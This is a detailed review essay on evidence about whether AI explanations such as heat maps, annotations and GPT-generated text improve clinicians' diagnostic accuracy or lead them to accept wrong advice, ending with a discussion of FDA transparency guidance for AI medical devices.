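According to Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the FDA's public information leaves out most of what manufacturers submit. A manufacturer may therefore have done a test, and the FDA may have seen the result, even if the public summary doesn't mention it. McNamara and colleagues may have missed some devices' explanations for the same reason, because they worked mainly from these summaries and consulted manufacturers' online documents only when a summary was ambiguous.

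Public information is also scarce in the European Union, where medical devices need a CE mark before sale. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of AI for intensive care, relied on manufacturers' websites for devices sold only in the EU because those devices' intended-use statements are not public. In January 2023, the public documents for 14 CE-marked radiology products in a medium-to-high risk class scored a median of 29% on a transparency checklist. Only one of the 14 products had public information about the validation of its explanations.

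Evidence that devices benefit patients is rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025.

| Stage | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
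| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated for outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Across all specialties, 28 of the 34 trials used a main endpoint, such as diagnostic accuracy, that can improve without making patients healthier.

The title claims more than the method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched PubMed for device names together with outcome terms, and collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages. They could easily have missed a trial that a hospital ran after clearance, especially if the published article did not give the product's name in a searchable form. They acknowledge that they may also have missed unregistered studies and manufacturers' internal ones. McNamara and colleagues cite studies suggesting that triage software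 can shorten waiting times and improve outcomes. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is therefore probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

Even a trial that measured patient outcomes would normally test a device as a whole, so it would not show whether a heat map added any benefit beyond the score.

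## Do explanations make clinicians more accurate?

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare AI with the explanation against the same AI without it. Suppose radiologists detect 80% of pneumothoraces on their own, 86% when they also see the model's score, and 87% when they see the score with a heat map. Researchers who compare only the first and last figures will attribute a gain of seven percentage points to explainable AI, although the heat map added only one of them.

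Many studies do not compare software that explains its findings with the same software without explanations. In a reader study of head CT scans by Novak (2026), the software listed the abnormalities it found and marked their locations. Thirty readers interpreted 150 scans with and without the software, two weeks apart. With the software, their sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, and their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. These figures are useful to a hospital considering the software, but the marks could account for all of the change or none of it.

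### What the positive studies compared

The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes 34 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. It classifies the effect as positive in 23 studies, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one.

This is weaker evidence for explanations than it appears, because the reviewers accepted studies that compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI. In one study they counted as positive, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 88.5% with AI and a heat map, but nearly all of that gain came from the AI's answer. Some of the other 22 positive studies may have the same problem, so the count does not show how often an explanation improved decisions.

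The studies are also small. Across all 51 studies in the review, the median number of participants was 10, with a range of 1 to 118. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. This is partly because their scoring rule put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in the high-risk group, however well designed it was. The rule is crude but sensible, since results from six radiologists at one hospital may not hold for radiologists elsewhere.

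The largest study, which the reviewers consider the most rigorous, tested 118 people who were not medical experts. They preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map and trusted them more. This study is also the strongest evidence for the review's suggestion that explanations by example work better than heat maps, so that suggestion is based largely on the responses of non-experts.

Explanations did much better in studies of clinicians' opinions than in tests of safety. Of 22 studies that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful in practice, 20 were positive. Only six explicitly tested safety, mostly by checking whether clinicians accepted wrong advice, and two of those were positive. Both used formats designed to make readers think twice, such as presenting the evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side.

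### A heat map for neurosurgeons

The neurosurgeon study is one of the few that separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to grade brain tumours called gliomas from MRI scans. The neurosurgeons had to decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each of 25 scans, they gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing a heat map.

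Their average accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's answer, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.002). It was 88.5% with the heat map, but this further increase was not significant (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88% of the scans.

| Stage | Correct | Wrong, although the AI was right | Wrong, and so was the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 626 | 94 | 39 |
| With the AI's answer | 654 | 58 | 47 |
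| With the heat map | 659 | 54 | 46 |

After seeing the AI's answer, the neurosurgeons still got 105 of 759 answers wrong. A good explanation could have convinced them that the AI was right in 58 of these cases and wrong in the other 47. They changed only 13 answers after seeing the heat map, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

The map may have been reasonably faithful to the model and still of little use to the neurosurgeons. Jin and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected the model's decisions best. The neurosurgeons complained that they could not tell from the map what the highlighted tissue meant. One of them wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, but there was more dead tissue elsewhere that was not highlighted.

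The order of the steps probably also reduced the heat map's effect. Participants had already committed to two answers when it appeared, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them reluctant to change their minds. The sample size was also a limitation, because the team based it on a pilot study in which the AI's answer had a large effect. They calculated that 13 participants would be enough to detect that effect, but detecting one as small as the heat map's would take many more.

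Before each heat map appeared, participants said whether they wanted to see an explanation. Of the 35 participants, 23 wanted one for fewer than 30% of their scans. Participants were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI.

### The emergency department study

Ud Din and colleagues give considerable weight to a study from two emergency departments in California. The original paper, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), does not support their claim that physicians there kept their diagnoses after seeing AI heat maps. In the study, software added a heat map to 1,855 chest X-rays early in the pandemic, and research assistants then asked physicians about 202 of them.

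In 41 cases (20%), the physician said the heat map had contributed to a decision. Physicians mentioned the treatment plan in 12 of these cases, further tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in six. Several reported that the software had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive. But the survey had no comparison group and did not assess whether any decision was correct, and physicians who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer.

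The study also could not have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer, because the heat map served as both. It used colour to show the software's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each pixel. Carlile and colleagues chose this display over a single number so that physicians would weigh the result against the rest of the clinical picture. The study is useful evidence that a heat map can fit into a busy department, but it does not show whether explanations improve accuracy.

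### Marks on head scans

Larger experiments have produced more favourable results. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries detected bleeding inside the skull. Everyone read the same 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. This is the right comparison, and the separate sessions avoid the problem of showing the explanation last.

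The annotations improved diagnostic performance and confidence compared with the other conditions, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. They also reduced under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance was more harmful than over-reliance and tended to occur when readers were very uncertain.

An example shows why this can happen. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 scans. Rejecting a tenth of its correct advice causes nine errors, while accepting half of its wrong advice causes five. Because an accurate model gives much more good advice than bad, even occasional distrust can cause many errors. The balance reverses for a less accurate model. At 60% accuracy, the same habits would cause six errors from rejecting good advice and 20 from accepting bad advice.

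The annotations probably helped partly because a small bleed is easy to overlook. A reader who receives only the prediction "haemorrhage" has to search the whole scan and may reject the prediction if they don't find the bleed. A mark shows them where to look, which helps whether or not it reflects how the model made its prediction. The annotations did not save time, and novices valued them more than experts did.

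### Step-by-step text for radiologists

The largest measured benefit comes from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case. One group had no AI, and the other three received text from GPT-4 in different formats.

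| Format | Average length | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 209 words | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The radiologists with step-by-step text were also 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard answer, but the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be close to zero. The standard answer often included a short reason, although Spitzer and colleagues describe it as a diagnosis without an explanation. For a woman with a tumour in her eye, for example, the standard answer listed the findings in the eye, liver and spine before suggesting that the cancer had spread from the eye.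 The experiment therefore mostly compares longer explanations with shorter ones.

A bigger problem is that the formats also changed the AI's diagnoses. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a standard answer. One extra correct case could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five points, if all of them followed the advice and would otherwise have been wrong. The first diagnosis on the list was right in only 13 cases, so better advice could explain the whole 9.7-point advantage of step-by-step text over the list. In three other cases, however, the correct diagnosis was second on the list.

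Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this and for other differences between the groups:

- When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience, specialist knowledge and computer skills, the advantage over the standard answer was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081).
- When they adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers, it shrank to 2.5 points. This may remove too much, because taking longer over a case could be how an explanation helps.
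- When they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the advantage remained significant. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high as with the standard answer.
- When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step text had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step text, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer.

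The last check compares the formats most fairly, but it leaves few cases and excludes those where the advice differed most. Together, the results suggest that step-by-step text helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points over a short answer. A hospital might not care how much of the gain came from better diagnoses rather than better explanations, since asking the model to reason step by step would provide both. The distinction matters more for newer models, whose diagnoses may depend less on how the user phrases the request. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which was already old when the radiologists took part in late 2025.

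Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists checking the reasoning and catching errors, but their figures give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step text and in 30.6% with the standard answer. When the diagnosis was right, they followed step-by-step advice slightly more often if the explanation contained an error (94.0%) than if it did not (90.8%). These percentages come from different cases, so small differences mean little, but errors in the explanation would probably have put off radiologists who were checking it closely. The list did worse than either other format, with radiologists following 80% of its wrong first diagnoses when the explanation was also wrong.

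### Similar images and clinical concepts

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, found that explanations by example had a small average effect. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The model for this task compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. Its explanation is in effect that the fetus is, for example, 30 weeks old because part of the image looks like part of a 30-week training image.

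The participants judged 65 images three times, at least a day apart. Their average error was 23.5 days when working alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates. Even with explanations, they rejected model estimates that were better than their own roughly twice as often as they followed ones that were worse.

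Participants varied widely around this average. Six improved with the explanation, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, two of them by more than four days. One of the four who got worse lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped looking at them. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them had generally improved, but nothing that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

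Some of this variation may be chance. Nobody repeated the second session without explanations, so the study does not show how much a person's error would have changed from day to day without them. A paired calculation from the ten individual results gives a 95% confidence interval for the average change in error from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study is therefore compatible with the explanations having a substantial benefit or none.

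The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring the head and comparing it with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye. They had never used heat maps to analyse images, and one participant found the explanations "very confusing" because the highlighted regions did not seem to correspond to the new image. Explanations in familiar terms might suit such users better.

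Chanda and colleagues tested explanations of that kind in two experiments with dermatologists. Their software pointed out the visible features that supported a diagnosis of melanoma or harmless mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reported that explanations increased confidence and trust among 116 participants, compared with AI without explanations, but did not significantly improve accuracy. In a 2025 eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than without them. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per person. An experiment can easily miss a gain of that size, though it would matter across thousands of patients if it also occurred in practice.

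### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the head CT and glioma results probably comes from the task. Small bleeds can be hard to find, and a mark on the scan helps clinicians find them. A glioma is usually easy to see but hard to grade from its appearance, so a heat map that highlights the tumour gives a neurosurgeon little help. By the same reasoning, a box around a faint pneumothorax should help more than a heat map over an obviously enlarged heart.

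Expertise matters for a similar reason, because a mark adds little for a reader who has already seen the abnormality. Fitton's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* quotes the abstract of a paper that found medical AI helped junior clinicians more than senior ones. The paper also found that AI helped more when clinicians saw its output together with the case than when they gave their own answer first. These findings concern AI assistance in general, but they suggest that the neurosurgeon study, which showed the heat map last, may have underestimated how much a heat map can help.

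The kind of explanation may matter too, although researchers have rarely compared different kinds under the same conditions. Ud Din and colleagues point to three studies of prostate MRI. Two tested heat maps and similar methods with ten radiologists each. In one, the radiologists rated the methods poorly, and in the other, the methods did not improve lesion detection. In the third study, seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. The comparison is suggestive, but the studies also differed in design, and seven radiologists is a very small sample.

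Design details can change the result even within one kind of explanation. In another study in the review, 16 clinicians were more accurate with heat maps from a network's earlier layers than with maps from its later layers, possibly because earlier layers have a finer grid. But more detail is not always better. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians were less accurate when the software added maps of the tumour's location to its advice than when they had only the simplest version.

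An explanation that mainly persuades people to accept the AI's answer will make them more accurate when the AI is better than they are and less accurate when it is worse. Two studies could therefore test equally persuasive heat maps and reach opposite conclusions. Researchers can tell persuasion from better judgment only by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

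Many of these studies are too small to detect the effects they test for. With about 24 radiologists per group, Spitzer and colleagues could estimate the difference between two formats only to within about seven points. The same design would need roughly 250 radiologists per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Experiments in which every reader tries every condition need far fewer people, because differences in skill between readers cancel out. Even so, a study with ten participants will usually miss a gain of two or three points, so finding no gain is weak evidence that the explanation does nothing.

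## Do explanations help people notice when the AI is wrong?

An explanation can help people reject a wrong prediction only if it looks different from the explanation of a correct one. A heat map that highlights the patient's shoulder might lead a radiologist to doubt a prediction of "pneumothorax, 0.91". A heat map over the lung, or a confident sentence about a pleural line, makes the same error look well founded. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger by knowingly giving people wrong advice.

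### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from a model that was right about 10 and wrong about 2. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's prediction with only a confidence score, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with similar images that shared the predicted diagnosis, or with a written explanation.

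The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a vision-language model that was not involved in the diagnosis. Its prompt included the predicted diagnosis and a request for the reasons behind it, so GPT-4V justified the prediction whether or not it was right. When the classifier mistook an unusual harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Xu and colleagues found that it rarely invented features and more often applied the textbook criteria for melanoma to features that were only partly present or hard to make out.

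The table shows how much each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their unaided answers. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses would cancel out.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
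| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, the average effect of the written explanation is

13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

At the study's AI accuracy of 83.3%, the net gain is 11.2 − 3.5, or about 7.7 points. It falls to zero at an accuracy of 61% (21.1/34.5), and at 50% people would do almost four points worse than on their own. This assumes the effects stay the same as the AI gets worse, but people who noticed frequent errors would probably follow it less.

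Accuracy fell more when the AI was wrong than it rose when the AI was right, partly because people were already right about 70% of the time on their own. That left 30 percentage points to gain and 70 to lose. If their unaided accuracy was similar on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, people who saw the written explanation corrected about 44% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and abandoned about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. With only a prediction and a confidence score, they corrected about 28% and abandoned about 21%. The written explanation therefore made people change their answers more often in both directions, without making them much better at judging when they should.

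The evidence that text is worse than a bare prediction is weaker than these averages suggest. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly larger with text (p = 0.035), but the two displays did not differ significantly for right advice (p = 0.183) or wrong advice (p = 0.108) taken separately. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the estimates for wrong advice are imprecise.

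Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for quality. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, text still raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than a heat map and 9 points more than similar images. Lay people apparently could not tell good text from bad. The AI helped them mainly with harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points across all displays. For melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, so the AI prevented many false alarms but hardly helped people find cancers they would have missed.

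*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as saying that, in the published version, text produced a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%, similar to the earlier figures.

### Physicians and the bare prediction

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph and listing up to three possibilities. The main diseases included Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average.

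| Display | Gain in first diagnosis | Gain in any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written explanation | 17.7 | 36.9 |

News reports focused on the first column. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) both reported that clinicians did best with only a prediction. Neither mentioned that the 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and text was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of text. If any of the three diagnoses counts, clinicians did best with the heat map.

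Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about two points with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much even if wrong advice misled them. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, the AI suggests Lyme disease, and the correct answer is pityriasis rosea. If the physician switches to Lyme disease, the AI has misled them, but their accuracy doesn't change because both diagnoses are wrong.

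Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). This supports the idea that experience protects people from deferring to the AI, but low accuracy can also make someone count as deferential. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of any two cases wrong 78% of the time, and could easily be classified this way.

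Physicians' confidence did appear to match their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if the diagnoses themselves are no better.

### A deliberately biased model

Clinicians who were more accurate to begin with were worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. Such a model repeats the same kind of error, like a pneumothorax network that relies on chest drains.

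The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive AI predictions with explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone.

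Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. With the biased model's predictions, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and adding explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped, even when the model was sound.

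Hospital clinicians see these conditions regularly, so medical training alone did not protect them from the AI's errors. One likely reason is that an image explanation can look normal when the model is wrong, as many heat maps for false alarms did in Chapagai and colleagues' work.

### Text, heat maps and both together

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggested finding alone, or with a Grad-CAM heat map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI model, but a single classifier made all the suggestions, 70% of which were right.

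Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with both text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a map alone. The text-only group also agreed with the AI more often overall, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

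Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. This rating is separate from whether the suggested finding was right, because an explanation can accurately describe a white patch in the lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues illustrate the possible combinations with four cases.

| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Effect on participants |
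|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (wrong) | Mostly incorrect | More accurate than with the suggestion alone |
| Aspiration (right) | Mostly incorrect | Less accurate than with the suggestion alone |
| Alveolar haemorrhage (wrong) | Mostly correct | More likely to accept the error |
| Pneumonia (right) | Mostly correct | High accuracy, especially with text |

Participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with a wrong AI suggestion when it came with a mostly correct text explanation than when it came with no explanation. A correct explanation can therefore mislead people. A faithful explanation could do the same if the model based its wrong answer on something that was really in the image.

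Text and maps together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the AI's suggestion, meaning a good explanation for a correct suggestion or a poor explanation for an incorrect one. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with the suggestion alone. But clinicians cannot choose to receive only such cases, and when the two did not match, accuracy fell by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). This helps explain why the displays did about equally well overall.

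For non-specialists, then, adding a heat map is a reasonable way to reduce the over-reliance that text explanations cause. Showing both explanations is not clearly better than showing none, and it takes longer. Participants averaged 43.1 seconds per X-ray with both and 36.0 seconds with neither.

But they preferred text to the heat map, ranking text first or second 78% of the time and the heat map last or second to last 77% of the time. On average, they also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

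### Trust in highlighted regions

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) compared two other ways of supporting a prediction in a study of 220 physicians. A "local" explanation highlighted part of a chest X-ray, while a "global" one showed similar images from earlier patients. ("Global" usually refers to explanations of a model's general behaviour, but here both types explain an individual case.) The participants included 132 radiologists (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*), and each physician read eight X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*).

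Both radiologists and other physicians trusted local explanations more than global ones, whether or not the advice was right, on a measure Prinster and colleagues call simple trust. The difference was barely statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.048). If it holds up, it would be a serious drawback of highlighting, because a mark that makes a finding easier to check may also make physicians trust the finding before they have checked it.

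The type of explanation also affected how accurately physicians diagnosed the X-rays, but it had no detectable effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the AI. A hospital that only asks its physicians whether an explanation influences them could therefore miss an effect on their accuracy.

A smaller survey suggests that a popular explanation format can still leave many AI errors uncorrected. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, whom they call physicians although 15% were medical students. The participants rated eight kinds of explanation, including heat maps, boxes, reports, chatbots and combinations of these. For each kind, they also assessed one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis.

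Across all formats, 50% of participants trusted the AI's wrong diagnoses. Participants rated a box with a report highest for understandability, completeness, speed and practical use, but 32% of the diagnoses they made with it were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Heat maps led to the most wrong diagnoses. But the AI was wrong in only one case per format, so an especially difficult X-ray could explain a poor result. The survey is better evidence that clinicians often accept wrong diagnoses with explanations than that any one format causes the errors.

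### Asking for the clinician's answer first

A common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to make users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance even when users also had explanations. The idea is that people who have already formed an opinion can compare the AI's advice with it.

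Xu and colleagues tested this by asking participants to make two decisions about each image and randomly varying when they saw the AI's prediction. In half of the conditions, participants answered unaided, then saw the prediction and gave a final answer. In the other half, they saw the prediction before their first answer, then reconsidered with it hidden.

Whether participants were asked for their own answer first or shown the AI's first made almost no difference to final accuracy. The difference was 0.5 points among lay people (p = 0.650) and 2.0 points among physicians (p = 0.572). Xu and colleagues still recommend asking for the user's answer first, because showing the AI's first increased the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

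Among physicians who saw written explanations, it rose by 19 points. The study split 153 physicians across eight conditions, about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to only about four physicians.

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may also be reluctant to abandon it, as Jin and colleagues suspected of the neurosurgeons in their study. Asking for the clinician's answer first therefore seems most suitable where wrong advice is common or especially dangerous. With an accurate model, asking first could lead clinicians to reject more good advice, which Gaube and colleagues found to be the more harmful error.

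### Showing uncertainty and limitations

Showing a confidence score is a simple way to tell people how certain the model is, but the score alone did not protect lay people in the skin study, who still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Wrong predictions can also have high confidence scores. A network that relies on chest drains may give a score of 0.91 to a patient whose lung has already re-expanded, and the high score would make the error more convincing.

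Ventura and colleagues tested whether warning people about a model's weaknesses works better. They had 418 lay people in the UK each assess 15 predictions about skin lesions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a saliency map and a reliability score, which showed how closely the photograph resembled the model's training data. Participants first received one of five introductions, which ranged from one with no examples to one with examples of both confident and unconfident predictions.

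One introduction added that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output. This was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance, and it did not reliably affect their trust in the system as a whole. The particular 15 predictions people happened to see explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

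The result is encouraging because such a warning is easy to add and needs no new explanation method. But the researchers measured trust ratings, so the study does not show that people with the warning would reject more wrong diagnoses. It also cannot show whether the reliability score helped, because everyone saw it. Trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not know the correct diagnoses. A hospital could do better by telling clinicians afterwards which of the AI's predictions a biopsy or later scan had contradicted.

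### Giving reasons for and against

A one-sided explanation leaves the reader to think of the objections. The skin study instructed GPT-4V to give only reasons that supported the prediction, but a developer could easily ask for both sides. For the pneumothorax example, a two-sided explanation might describe a thin line near the chest wall and also lung markings that continue beyond it, which suggest a fold of skin. A radiologist who had noticed only the line would then know to check the lung markings too.

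The review by Ud Din and colleagues offers some support for this approach, since only formats of this kind produced positive results in tests of safety. Listing other diagnoses does not seem to be enough, because radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues often followed wrong advice from such lists. Each reason on a list supports its own diagnosis, and none explains why the first diagnosis might be wrong.

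When clinicians are shown reasons against the AI's predictions, some will reject predictions that are right. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 scans. If the counterarguments lead clinicians to reject an extra 5% of its correct advice, they cause 4.5 new errors. To offset these, they would have to prevent 4.5 errors on the ten scans where the AI is wrong, so clinicians would have to reject an extra 45% of its wrong advice.

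## What do US regulators expect?

US regulators mainly ask manufacturers for facts about a device, and sometimes for enough information to let a clinician check a recommendation. Both requests are easy to mistake for a demand for explanations. If a network scores an X-ray "pneumothorax, 0.91", an explanation would tell the radiologist what in that X-ray produced the score. A disclosure about the device would be the same for every patient, and would include facts such as its intended use, its training data and how many pneumothoraces it misses.

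A program that suggests a drug dose can let a clinician check the basis of its recommendation by showing the patient's kidney function beside the guideline it applied, because the clinician can look up the guideline. Even a perfectly faithful heat map might not be enough if the radiologist can't tell what in the highlighted area mattered.

Manufacturers must follow statutes and regulations, but they may use an alternative to the recommendations in FDA guidance if it satisfies the law.

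### The transparency principles of 2024

The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, developed with Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, treats a model's logic as one part of transparency. The regulators use "logic" for an account either of how the software arrived at its output or of what a decision rests on. They consider it valuable to give users this logic "when this information is available and easily understood".

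A deep network rarely meets both conditions, because its weights are available but hard to understand, and an easily understood heat map may not show the logic. The definition also covers two different things, so a generated sentence about a pleural line could count as the basis for a diagnosis even if the network got its score from a chest drain.

The principles are voluntary, and most concern facts about the device, such as known failure modes and patient groups that are scarce in the training data. The regulators also suggest on-screen warnings when an input has certain features. For example, software for detecting pneumothorax could warn radiologists that it misses more cases in patients without a chest drain. This might help a radiologist more than a heat map would, although it would not explain the 0.91.

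### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published as a draft in January 2025, recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to market an AI device. The FDA's website still marked it "not for implementation" in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority topics. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

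Under the draft, manufacturers should use a device's labelling, which includes the manual and other written material that comes with it, to tell users that the device uses AI, what its inputs are, what its output means, and where the training and test data came from. They should also give performance figures with confidence intervals, both overall and for important subgroups, and list all known limitations.

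Only one item on this list directly concerns explanations. Manufacturers should explain any extra "metrics or visualizations" that add context to the model's output. If the software displays a heat map, the labelling should explain it, but software without a heat map doesn't need to add one. If users can switch the map on and off, the manufacturer should also tell the FDA how this might affect users' decisions.

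The FDA considers explanations potentially valuable for transparency and for users' confidence in the output, but warns that poorly designed or untested ones "could also significantly mislead users". It therefore recommends that manufacturers validate explanations through "appropriate testing".

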